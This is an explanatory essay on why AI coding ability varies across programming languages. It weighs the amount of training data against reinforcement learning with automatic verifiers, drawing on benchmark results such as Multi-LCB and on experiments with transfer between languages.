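# Why AI coding ability differs across programming languages and frameworks

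## Training data and automatic checking as explanations

How well large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary English depends heavily on the programming language. A model may answer a request correctly in Python, the most common language in research on such models. Asked for the same thing in Fortran, an older language that scientists still use for numerical work, it may produce a program that does not run. Researchers usually give two explanations. The first is that training data contain far more Python than Fortran. The second is that developers improve their models by having them attempt tasks and checking the results automatically, and they have done this much more for Python than for Fortran.

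The gap is large on contest problems, in which a program reads some input, computes an answer and prints it, and the answer is either right or wrong. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 3 4B, a small, freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 499 of these problems. The model solved about 34% in Python, but only 10 or 11% in Lua, Julia and R, which are used in games, scientific computing and statistics respectively. It solved 1% in OCaml, a language popular with academic computer scientists, and 0%, after rounding, in Fortran.

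Stronger models show the same weakness in even rarer languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five frontier models on 80 problems in five esoteric languages, which were invented as curiosities and which hardly anyone uses. The best score was 11.2%, or about nine of the 80 problems. GPT-5.4 achieved it in Befunge-98, where the program is a grid of characters and execution can run up, down, left or right. The score on the same problems in Python was 100%.

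### Languages, frameworks and ecosystems

A programming language is a notation with fixed rules of grammar and meaning, together with a compiler or interpreter, the software that makes a computer run the code. A framework is a large body of ready-made code that provides the basic structure of an application, to which the programmer adds the rest. React, for instance, is a JavaScript framework for the visible part of websites. A language's ecosystem is everything built around it, including frameworks, smaller libraries of reusable code, testing tools and forums where people answer each other's questions.

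A model can be good at a language and bad at a framework built on it. JavaScript is among the most common languages in public code, but if a JavaScript framework changed its commands last month, almost no examples of the new commands exist yet. The ease of automatic checking also varies within a language. A program can test whether a sorting function works in a fraction of a second, but it is much harder to automate checking whether a web page looks the way the client wanted.

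Researchers call a programming language high-resource if there is a lot of public code to train on, and low-resource if there is little. Ten of the 619 languages in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, make up more than 90% of it. Low-resource languages can still matter a great deal to the people who use them, as Fortran and R do.

### How a model learns to program

In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, developers run a very large collection of text and code through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They don't check at this stage whether the programs work. The model learns to write code that resembles the code in the collection, and since most published code more or less works, the model's code often works too.

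Some of what a model learns from training code applies to every language. For example, a program testing whether a number is prime only needs to try divisors up to the square root, whether it is written in Fortran or Python. Other details are specific to one language. R has three interfaces for reading input, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues note that only one way of reading from standard input, which contest programs use to receive their data, is portable. A model could produce the right algorithm for a contest problem and still fail in R because it hadn't learned this detail. Such details have fewer chances to appear in training data when a language is rare, which is the most natural reason to expect the quantity of code to matter.

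Post-training, the later stages of training, includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the scorer can be a verifier, a program that automatically checks whether an answer is correct. Reinforcement learning that uses a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

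*Agnostics* includes a beginner's exercise in which a program must read a whole number and print "True" if the number is not prime and "False" if it is. A verifier runs each attempt twice, checking that the input 2 produces "False" and the input 10 produces "True". The attempt earns a reward of 1 if both outputs match and 0 otherwise. Because the verifier checks only the output, it works equally well for Python and OCaml, provided that someone has installed the right compiler and configured the verifier to use it. A training environment is a task together with the software needed to run and check attempts at it.

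RLVR moved quickly from a specialist technique to a standard stage of training. In his December 2025 essay *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described it as the year's major addition to the training recipe (quoted in Willison 2025). He wrote that RLVR improved capability so much per dollar that it took up computing power laboratories had meant for pre-training. If that is right, how much RLVR a language or framework gets could matter as much as how much training data it has.

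### What one group of attempts contributes

The details of the algorithm matter here, because they limit what automatic checking can do for a rare language. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of *G* attempts at the same task, and the verifier gives each attempt *i* a reward *R*ᵢ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

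*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. It also limits how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability.

If the model makes eight attempts and one is correct, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The one success therefore has much more weight in training than each failure. If four attempts were correct, the advantages would be +1 and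 −1. If seven were correct, the one failure would get −2.65 and each success +0.38.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. Programmers avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the divisor, which makes every advantage 0, or by discarding the group. Either way, the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed, so with GRPO the model learns only from tasks that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

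A rough calculation with the scores above shows how strongly this affects a rare language. If every problem were equally difficult and the model succeeded on 34% of attempts, as Qwen 3 4B does in Python, about 96 in every hundred groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, as in OCaml, only about eight in a hundred would, and at a true zero none would, however good the verifier. Real problems vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but the model must produce a correct program before the reward can have any effect, and its chance of doing so comes largely from pre-training. Developers can improve the odds of getting a correct program, for example by starting with easier problems, sampling larger groups or putting advice about the language into the prompt.

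### Reading a score

Most scores in this field are pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Because a model's output varies between runs, researchers usually average the score over several. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on contest problems in twelve languages, averages over ten runs and counts a solution as correct only if it compiles and passes every hidden test without crashing or running out of time. A pass@1 of 34% could therefore mean that the model always solves the same third of the problems, or that it solves two-thirds of them about half the time.

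Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, can inflate any such score. LiveCodeBench, the Python test on which *Multi-LCB* builds, limits the problem by recording when each contest problem first appeared, so that evaluators can use only problems newer than a model's training data. Contamination can also distort comparisons between languages, because it may not affect them equally. If contestants have posted solutions to a problem in Python but not in Kotlin, a model can recall the Python answer but has to work out the Kotlin one, so the gap between its scores is partly due to memory. Ivanova and colleagues report signs that contamination differs between languages.

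The best-known scores for AI coding ability come from tests in Python. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a rise from single digits to over 95% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short problems, all in Python. That rise doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to other kinds of programming.

### Karpathy's argument about verifiability

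Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues give both explanations for the language gap. The obvious one is that some languages have vastly more training data. The one they call subtler is that supervised fine-tuning needs carefully chosen examples and reinforcement learning needs carefully built environments. Both require people who know the language well, and they are hard to find for a language like Fortran.

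The more general and more famous version of the checking explanation concerns automation as a whole rather than programming languages. Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, starts with the computers of the 1980s. He suggests that to forecast which jobs they would change, one would have asked how far a job followed rules that a programmer could write down, as typing and bookkeeping did. For neural networks, he says, the best question is how far a computer can check the result, because whatever it can check can also be used as a training signal. Willison excerpted the core of the argument on his weblog in the same month.

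Karpathy says an environment in which a model can practise must be resettable, so that each attempt can start afresh; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Contest programming easily meets all three conditions. A large commercial application may be too inefficient if building it and running its tests takes an hour, and the design of a web page is hard to score automatically. Where the conditions aren't met, Karpathy thinks progress has to come from lucky generalization or from weaker methods such as imitation. He uses this to explain what people call the jagged frontier, where models are superb at one task and poor at another that looks no harder to a human.

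Karpathy's argument doesn't fully explain the gaps between programming languages. He lists code as a single verifiable domain, next to mathematics, but a Fortran program is as checkable as a Python program. The compiler is free, the tests run automatically, and all three of his conditions hold. If being checkable in principle were enough, models should have improved at both languages together, and small models, at least, plainly have not. Verifiability can explain the gap only if developers built environments for Python and trained models on them, but did so much less, or not at all, for Fortran.

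In the conversation recorded in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) attributes a model's strengths to a combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care". He says there are probably many checkable tasks for which laboratories never built environments because the economic value was too low. The page also gives a rough formula that multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. The formula deserves less weight than the spoken remarks because it comes from a summary that Karpathy had a language model write, and that he labelled as such.

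Two of Karpathy's examples in that conversation support different explanations. He attributes the sharp improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to pre-training, though some observers took it for a general gain in ability. If he is right, added data caused the improvement even in an activity that is about as easy to check as any. He also says that models now write programs that run but are often bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organized, probably because training includes no reward for elegance, or no good enough one. This example favours checking as the explanation, because the language and, roughly, the stock of code are the same throughout, yet the programs have improved more in whether they run, which tests measure, than in elegance, which tests miss. But this is one programmer's impression, and training data could also explain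 it, since much published code is bloated and repetitive too.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The two explanations can be tested if they are stated as strong hypotheses. The data hypothesis is that the density of code in pre-training determines how well a model does. If so, scores should rise and fall with the amount of public code in each language, and adding code in a weak language should close its gap with the others. The checking hypothesis is that performance depends on whether the model has been trained against a reliable verifier. If so, a rare language should catch up once someone trains a model on it with a good verifier, and a common framework should lag if its results are hard to check.

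Comparing Python with Fortran cannot show whether training data or automatic checking explains the difference, because both hypotheses predict that AI will do better in Python. Popular languages have the most code and, because they are popular, also attract the most training environments. Separating the two explanations requires languages that have plentiful data or easy checking but not both, or experiments that change one and hold the other constant.

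| Case | If the density of data decides | If checkable rewards decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rare language, with reinforcement learning against a good verifier | Stays well behind Python | Catches up with Python |
| Common framework whose results are hard to check | Does well, because examples abound | Lags |
| Rare language, with more code but no reinforcement learning | Gap closes as code accumulates | Gap largely remains |
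| Language with almost no public code but a perfect checker, before any training against it | Fails | Also fails, until someone trains against the checker |

As the last row indicates, a poor score in a language with an excellent compiler is evidence against the checking hypothesis only if model developers used that compiler in training, which outsiders often do not know.

"Catching up" has to be measured against the model's Python score on the same tasks. Doubling a score of 10% through training is worthwhile, but if the same model scores 34% in Python, most of the gap remains. An improvement over the model's own starting point shows only that checking helps, which hardly anyone doubts.

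Three complications make the hypotheses harder to separate than they appear in the table. First, training in one language can improve a model in another (transfer). If reinforcement learning in Python transferred fully to Fortran, the lack of Fortran environments would not matter, and any remaining gap would be evidence for the data explanation. Second, some experiments mix the two causes. A team can have a model write thousands of programs in a rare language, then train it on those that pass their tests. This adds data, but it works only because a verifier selected the programs. Third, GRPO itself links the hypotheses because, as the arithmetic above showed, it has nothing to reinforce when none of a model's attempts are correct. Before looking at the evidence, the most plausible view is probably that a model needs some minimum of data before checking can help, and that checking accounts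 for most of the improvement beyond that point. This view is testable because it implies that adding much more code beyond the minimum should help rather little.

### Rival explanations

Some languages may be harder to write correctly. In a statically typed language, the compiler rejects a program whose data types do not match, while Python would run it and might still print the right answer. Fortran has no built-in dictionary, the structure Python programmers use to look things up by name, so a Fortran program has to include its own search code. Ivanova and colleagues found weaker results in languages that are statically typed or less widespread, a grouping that combines a design feature with a shortage of data.

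A low score can also come from the test. In the prime-number exercise, the verifier checks for the word "True". Python prints a true value that way, but Fortran by default prints "T" and R prints "TRUE", so a program with correct logic can fail because of its output format. The exercise specifies the format, and following instructions is part of the task, but Python programs meet this requirement by default. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model in a test, which sets the time limit, the number of attempts and the available tools. A coding agent, a model that can run its program, read the error message and try again, may quickly fix a mistake that would cause a single attempt to fail.

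Ivanova and colleagues point out that two broad benchmarks, McEval and BigCodeBench, use different tasks for different languages, so a lower score in one language may only mean that its tasks were harder. Giving every language the same tasks avoids this, although tasks that suit one language can still be awkward in another.

Commercial priorities are another possible explanation, and they may underlie both the data and the checking hypotheses. A company that sells coding tools to web developers has reason to buy data, hire experts and build training environments for JavaScript, but little reason to do so for Fortran. Its models' strengths would then follow the market, and the apparent effects of data and checking would partly reflect the company's spending. This is hard to rule out by observing finished models, because developers seldom publish what went into training. Researchers can test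 it better by changing an open model's data or rewards themselves, because they know exactly what they changed.

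## The same contest problems in twelve languages

Most coding benchmarks were originally written in Python, so the first researchers who wanted to test models on the same problems in several languages had to translate them.

### MultiPL-E and its translated tests

Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, translated two Python benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, into 18 other languages. MBPP is a collection of about a thousand short exercises, which *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Multilingual Code Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes as tailored to beginners. The model receives the opening line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a comment explaining what the function should do, and it writes the rest. Unit tests call the function with particular values and compare the results with the right answers.

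For each language, the team wrote a small program, typically about 200 lines long, that converted the opening line, the comment and the tests. They didn't have to translate any solutions, because the model would generate those. The conversion still involved many small decisions, such as replacing "True" in the comments with 1 for Perl, which has no separate values for true and false.

Some of these decisions changed the scores. The Perl prompts included lines that named the function's inputs. When the researchers removed those lines, the score of Codex, an OpenAI model, fell by 8 percentage points. Writing the comments in a different style raised its Racket score by 1.9 points and lowered its PHP score by 3.1.

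On the HumanEval problems, Codex solved 45.9% in Python and did about equally well in JavaScript, C++, Scala and TypeScript. It generally did better in popular languages, but Lua came ninth, with more than 40%, although it accounted for only 0.2% of activity on GitHub. The data hypothesis doesn't easily explain Lua's score. Perhaps writing short functions takes so little knowledge of a language that a model can learn enough from a small amount of code. On contest problems, which are harder, Qwen 3 4B scored only about a third as high in Lua as in Python.

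MultiPL-E eventually became too easy to separate the best models, which score above 95% on HumanEval in Python. The problems have also been public for years, so models may have seen the answers. Some wrong programs probably pass too, because each problem has few tests. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 7.8 tests per translated HumanEval problem and three per translated MBPP problem.

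Translation may distort scores on harder benchmarks. Wang and colleagues translated 267 tasks in which the model has to write classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 48.06% of them in Python but between 0.12% and 15.26% in PHP, C++, C#, Java and JavaScript. Java and JavaScript are among the most widely used languages, so a shortage of training code is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Some of it may come from the translated tests, which have to follow each language's rules for classes and private functions.

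### How Multi-LCB reuses one set of tests

*Multi-LCB*, published in June 2026, uses tests that supply text to a program and check the text it prints, so the tests don't have to be translated into each language. Its problems come from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from three contest sites. AtCoder and Codeforces already require complete programs that read and print text. LeetCode requires a Python function, so Ivanova and colleagues wrote software that converts its tests into the same text format.

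For example, one LeetCode problem gives the list [3, 2, 2] and the number 2, and the right answer is 3. In the converted version, the program receives "3 2 2" on one line and "2" on the next, and passes if it prints "3". If the input is a grid, the first line gives the number of rows. The tests no longer depend on the programming language, so the same hidden tests work for all twelve. The prompts are also the same apart from the name of the language. Ivanova and colleagues inspected about 500 tasks by hand and found none in which a feature of one language caused an inconsistency.

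In their main comparison, the researchers tested 24 models on problems from February to May 2025, with ten runs per model. All the scores for ten attempts are multiples of 1/131, which implies that there were 131 problems from this period. With so few, a score near 70% has a standard error of about four points from the choice of problems alone. Comparisons between languages are somewhat more reliable, because the problems are identical. The researchers also compared their Python scores with published ones and found an average difference of about three points, though a few differed by eight or more. A gap of a few points between languages is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

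The weights of all 24 models are public, and the newest models are from the summer of 2025, so the scores do not show how well the proprietary systems of late 2026 write Rust or Scala. The scores are useful because many models from different developers attempted the same problems.

The table gives pass@1 scores, in per cent, for three of the strongest models and one small one. The three are OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. "Medium" is the amount of reasoning GPT-OSS-120B does before it answers. The small model, ByteDance's Seed-Coder-8B, answers without long reasoning.

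| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | C# | Rust | Ruby | Scala | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 54.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 66.5 | 47.7 | 49.4 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 | 27.0 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 23.0 |

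### Different models have different weak languages

Across all the models, Python has the highest average at 48.2%, followed by Java and C++ at about 44%, and Scala has the lowest at less than 29%. This order roughly matches what the data hypothesis predicts, but the order within individual models often doesn't.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 26 points lower in Rust than in Python, and 25 points lower in Ruby. GPT-OSS-120B scores about 70% in all three languages but does worse in C# and Scala. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is nearly eight points behind Qwen in Python but 15 points ahead in Rust. All three models score slightly higher in C++ than in Python.

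The supply of public code cannot be the whole reason that models do better in some languages than in others. Model developers all have access to much the same code, so if supply decided everything, their models would differ in overall strength but do worst in the same languages. Ruby ranks eighth and Kotlin fifteenth in the GitHub ranking that Ivanova and colleagues cite, yet Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores 67.7% in Kotlin and only 49.4% in Ruby.

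Some difference between developers must also matter, but it need not be reinforcement learning. Developers filter public code differently, weight languages differently, and buy or generate private data. Any of these could make one model weak in Ruby and another weak in Scala. The results are evidence against the simplest version of the data hypothesis, but they don't establish the checking hypothesis.

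Between the original Qwen3-235B and the July 2025 Thinking version, the Python score rose from 58.9% to 74.0% and the Scala score from 33.6% to 57.6%, while the Ruby score rose only from 46.6% to 49.4%. The two versions are the same size, and Ivanova and colleagues list the same cut-off date for their training data. The public supply of Scala and Ruby code did not change enough in a few months to explain the uneven gains. If most of the additional training was post-training, as seems likely, then post-training can greatly change which languages a model is good at.

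Seed-Coder-8B's results suggest the same thing. It scores between 20.4% and 27.0% in all twelve languages, and its Python score is slightly below its own average. Two other models that are weak at contest problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Devstral-Small, have nearly as even scores. Pre-training may give a model enough knowledge of all twelve languages to solve the easier problems, with the large gaps appearing when developers train it to reason through harder ones, mostly in a few languages. One exception is DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an older model with no reasoning mode, which scores 17.2% in Python and 2.6% in Rust. Low scores also limit how large the gaps can be, since a model that scores 22% in one language can't score 26 points lower in another.

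### What ten attempts add

Pass@10 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. It helps show whether a model with a low pass@1 score in Rust cannot write certain programs or just makes frequent mistakes.

With ten attempts, Qwen3-235B-Thinking solves 87.0% of the problems in Python and 82.4% in Rust, so the gap shrinks from 26 points to less than five. GPT-OSS-120B solves 87.0% in Python and 84.0% in both C# and Scala, its weak languages. In these languages, the models can solve nearly as many problems as in Python, but they do so less consistently, which accounts for most of the deficit. Ruby is an exception, as Qwen still trails its Python score by 15 points after ten attempts.

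Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because the problems a model can't solve in any language cap its score, and both languages approach that cap as the number of attempts grows. Even so, these results fit poorly with the idea that the models have seen too little Rust or C# to write it. A developer using GRPO to improve Qwen's Rust would also have plenty of correct solutions to reinforce, since the model solves many of the problems in at least some of its attempts.

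### Could the test itself produce the gaps?

Ivanova and colleagues gave every program six seconds for each test and four gigabytes of memory. Python is slow, so a shared time limit should hurt it more than Rust or C++, and if the limit distorts the comparison, it probably makes Python's lead look too small. Ruby is also slow, and running the full benchmark took more than 17 minutes on average in Ruby, compared with less than four in Kotlin. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 70.2% in Ruby under the same limit, so six seconds is evidently enough for most correct Ruby programs. Qwen may lose some points by writing slower Ruby programs.

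Startup time doesn't explain much either. Java, Kotlin and Scala programs all run on the Java virtual machine, which has to start before the program can. Models do about as well in Java as in C++, so this delay can't explain their weaker results in Scala.

The compiler versions are a more serious concern. In their description of the experiment, Ivanova and colleagues list Java 21 and, for C#, .NET 8. In an appendix, they list Java 8, a 2016 version of Scala, and Mono 6.12, an older system for running C#. If they used the older versions, programs that used newer features would have failed to compile even if their logic was right. That might account for much of GPT-OSS-120B's weakness in C# and Scala. It would also fit the model's high scores after ten attempts, since some attempts would happen to avoid the newer features. DeepSeek-R1-0528 loses only four or five points in these languages,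 so it may write in an older style.

Rust and Ruby are therefore better evidence that different models are weak in different languages. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 70% in both with the same compilers, tests and limits, so the set-up did not prevent Qwen from scoring as high.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) that running tests is trivial in Python compared with Rust or C++, where compiling a program and assembling its libraries can fail for reasons unrelated to its logic. Contest programs avoid much of this trouble because they seldom need outside libraries, but they still have to compile. Ivanova and colleagues found many more compilation errors in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python. They also found more crashes in Java, C# and Go, where a program has to explicitly convert its input from text into numbers.

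A competent Go programmer knows how to read a line of numbers, and a model that doesn't has a real but narrow weakness in Go, so these errors aren't obviously flaws in the test. Models also score well in Java despite its strict compiler and wordy input handling, which shows that they can learn to avoid such errors.

In nearly every language, the most common failure was a program that ran but printed the wrong answer. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that finding the right algorithm is the main difficulty. Some wrong answers may still come from the language. Whole numbers in Python can grow as large as needed, for instance, but the usual ones in Java and C++ have a fixed size, so a large sum can give a wrong result without an error. A model that writes Java as it would write Python can therefore choose the right algorithm and still print a wrong answer.

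Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an earlier Alibaba model, scores 28.8% in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type annotations, but 6.3% in JavaScript itself. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scores 22.6% in JavaScript. The larger model probably has some habit, perhaps in how it reads input, that makes otherwise correct JavaScript programs fail. Neither a shortage of JavaScript training data nor the difficulty of checking JavaScript code could explain this pattern.

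Scores also depend on sampling settings. The main scores come from a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. When Ivanova and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score in Rust rose from 47.7% to 54.2%, while its scores in Python and Ruby hardly changed. This narrowed the gap between Python and Rust by about a quarter, to just under 20 points.

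### Contamination and the gap between languages

Qwen3-235B-Thinking's gap between Python and Rust is nearly the same on the full benchmark of 1,055 problems as on the recent ones. On the full set, it scores 85.6% in Python and 58.8% in Rust, a gap of 26.8 points, compared with 26.3 points on the recent problems. If the model had memorized Python solutions to the older problems, the gap should be much larger on the full set. The model does better on the older problems in every language, and by similar amounts in most. That gain could come from contamination, from older problems being easier, or from both.

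This doesn't rule out contamination for other models. Ivanova and colleagues list a cut-off date of 5 August 2025 for GPT-OSS-120B, which is later than every problem in the test. OpenAI released the model that day, so its training data presumably end earlier, but if the listed date is right, the model could have trained on any of the problems. Memorized solutions could help explain its high scores, but they are a less obvious explanation for why the scores are so similar in nine or ten languages.

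### Models tuned on few programming languages

The spread across languages is widest in two Nvidia models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B. Nvidia tuned the first on reasoning about mathematics, science and code, and the second on reasoning about code alone. Ivanova and colleagues say neither model was explicitly trained on multiple programming languages. On the recent problems, OpenReasoning-Nemotron scores 2.8% in Rust and 64.4% in Python, where it almost matches DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model about twenty times its size. OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron scores 1.1% in Rust and 56.0% in Python.

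The open-source project Open-R1 tuned OlympicCoder-32B mainly on C++ solutions, which makes it a useful comparison. Ivanova and colleagues report its scores for a longer period, July 2024 to May 2025. The next table compares it with OpenReasoning-Nemotron and with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a general coding model of the same size that wasn't tuned on reasoning in this way.

| Model | Tuned mainly on | Python | C++ | Java | Ruby | PHP | Go | Rust | Scala |
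|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | Maths, science and code reasoning | 69.8 | 49.5 | 41.9 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 12.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| OlympicCoder-32B | C++ reasoning | 51.3 | 51.9 | 47.9 | 45.3 | 43.3 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | General coding | 27.4 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 24.1 | 27.0 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

OpenReasoning-Nemotron beats the general model by more than 40 points in Python and is well ahead in C++ and Java, but it is behind in Ruby, PHP, Go, Rust and Scala. Its tuning seems to have helped in some common languages and had no effect, or even a harmful one, in others. The harm may be partly superficial, since with ten attempts the model solves 18.3% of the recent problems in Rust and 39.7% in Go, compared with 2.8% and 11.5% with one. Perhaps it often uses Python habits, or writes Python itself, when prompted for Rust. But it solves 84.0%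 in Python with ten attempts, so most of its gap between Python and Rust remains, unlike Qwen's.

OlympicCoder's performance is much more even across languages. It does as well in Python as in C++, and it beats the general model in all twelve. Its lead is about 24 points in Python and C++, 21 in Ruby and nine in Rust, but only three in Scala. If its tuning data was mostly C++ solutions, much of what it learned carried over to other languages.

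One possible reason for the difference is that C++, like other compiled languages, requires many details that Python leaves out, such as the type of every variable. A model tuned mostly on Python seldom has to produce these details. If the code in OpenReasoning-Nemotron's tuning was mostly Python, which its scores suggest but do not prove, that would explain why it does so much worse than OlympicCoder in Rust. It would not explain why OlympicCoder does so well in Ruby, which doesn't require these details, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron does badly. The two models also differ in the subjects and amount of their tuning, the model they started from and the source of the worked solutions. With so few models, we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the choice of language.

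The comparison shows that a model can get excellent results in Python while failing almost completely in Rust, and that the later stages of training can produce this gap. It is weaker evidence about verifiers, because both teams tuned their models on written examples. To learn whether rewards transfer between languages, researchers have to change only the language of the reward.

### Reinforcement learning in one language, tests in another

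Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-SFT*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, by reinforcement learning on 6,617 Codeforces problems and measured its score on 377 others. They ran the training separately in each of eleven languages. For each of three less common ones (Go, PHP and Ruby), they compared the effect of training in that language with the average effect of training in the other ten.

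Training in Go, PHP or Ruby steadily improved the model's scores in that language. Training in other languages helped little and sometimes lowered the scores. To check whether Meta's post-training was responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment with versions of the model they had fine-tuned themselves, and got similar results. They also cite a 2025 study by Baltaji and colleagues, which found that putting examples from one language into the prompt for a task in another often led to worse results than giving no examples.

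This is better evidence for the checking hypothesis than anything in the *Multi-LCB* scores. The model's pre-training, the problems and the tests were the same throughout. Only the language used for reinforcement learning changed, and the model's Go improved mainly when that language was Go. If the same is true of larger models, a developer that does nearly all its reinforcement learning in Python should expect the other languages to fall behind. The checking hypothesis also makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning in Go would bring a model's Go up to the level of its Python, which the experiment doesn't show.

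Wu and colleagues suspected that transfer failed because the model's representations of equivalent programs differed too much between languages. People write about the same subjects in English and French, and some web pages contain both. But programmers rarely write the same program in Python and Ruby, because they use the two languages for different purposes, so a model has few chances to learn that programs in different languages do the same thing.

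To supply such examples, they took 3,111 problems with Python solutions and had a larger model translate the solutions into seven other languages. They ran the translations and discarded those that failed the problems' tests. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions plus 142,000 of these programs, before any reinforcement learning. They compared three ways of choosing the programs:

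- solutions in only one language, the one they would later use for reinforcement learning;
- solutions in eight languages, with each problem appearing in only one of them;
- solutions in eight languages, with every problem appearing in all of them.

After reinforcement learning in C++ or Python, the model that had seen every problem in all eight languages generally transferred best to Go, PHP and Ruby, which were not among the eight. Mixing languages without this overlap helped less, and only in some cases. All three versions of the training data had the same number of programs and covered the same problems, so the advantage came from how the examples were arranged.

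The researchers also examined the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes a program. For 312 new programs translated into Go, PHP and Ruby, they checked whether each program's representation was closer to its own translation's than to those of the other programs. This was true more often in the model trained on matching programs, especially in the middle layers. The result fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove that closer representations caused the better transfer.

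Even more surprisingly, for target languages among the eight, reinforcement learning in Python sometimes worked better than doing both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning in the target language. Wu and colleagues conjecture that models learn more effectively in languages they already know well. If so, the amount of public code matters indirectly, because it determines which languages are good for learning general programming skills, and matching programs then help spread those skills to the other languages.

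They also point out that poor transfer matters little in practice for contest problems, because the description is in English and the tests only check printed output. A developer who wants a model to write better Ruby can reward it for Ruby directly. Transfer matters more when the task itself contains code. In a second experiment, the model had to judge whether a program submitted to Codeforces was correct, which requires real submissions in each language. The evaluation set had 75,194 of these in Java and 992 in PHP. Matching programs improved transfer here too.

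The model in these experiments was small and weak. Even after 500 steps of reinforcement learning in Python, it solved only about 12% of the Python problems, and it did not produce the long reasoning that stronger models use. Wu and colleagues expect their method to help larger reasoning models too, but they haven't tested it on any. OlympicCoder's gains in Ruby and PHP suggest that transfer may be easier for a model four times as large, or when the training consists of worked solutions.

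## Adding training data for rare languages

The data hypothesis predicts that a model will improve in a rare language when developers train it on more code in that language. This is awkward to test because little more code exists. Researchers have instead given the existing code a larger share of training, repeated it, had models write new code, and mixed in code from other languages.

### How much code each language has

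BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built The Stack v2 from an archive of public GitHub repositories. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues list the shares of eight languages in it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives sizes in gigabytes for both the collection without duplicates and the part used to train StarCoder2-15B, a coding model with 15 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

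| Language | Share of The Stack v2 | Size without duplicates (GB) | Used for StarCoder2-15B (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 17.04% | 1,115.4 | 200.0 |
| Java | 8.38% | 548.0 | 199.7 |
| C++ | 5.41% | 353.9 | 211.3 |
| Python | 3.56% | 233.3 | 191.6 |
| Lua | 0.53% | 33.9 | 15.2 |
| R | 0.35% | 22.4 | 19.1 |
| Julia | 0.10% | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Fortran | 0.07% | 4.7 | 3.6 |

The two sets of figures are consistent. Dividing the size of each of the four common languages by its share gives a total of about 6,550 gigabytes, slightly more than the 6,457 that Lozhkov and colleagues report for 32 popular languages. Their figures also support the claim that ten languages make up over 90% of the collection, but only if the ten include HTML, Markdown and SQL, which people use to lay out web pages, format text and query databases. HTML alone makes up more than a third of the collection.

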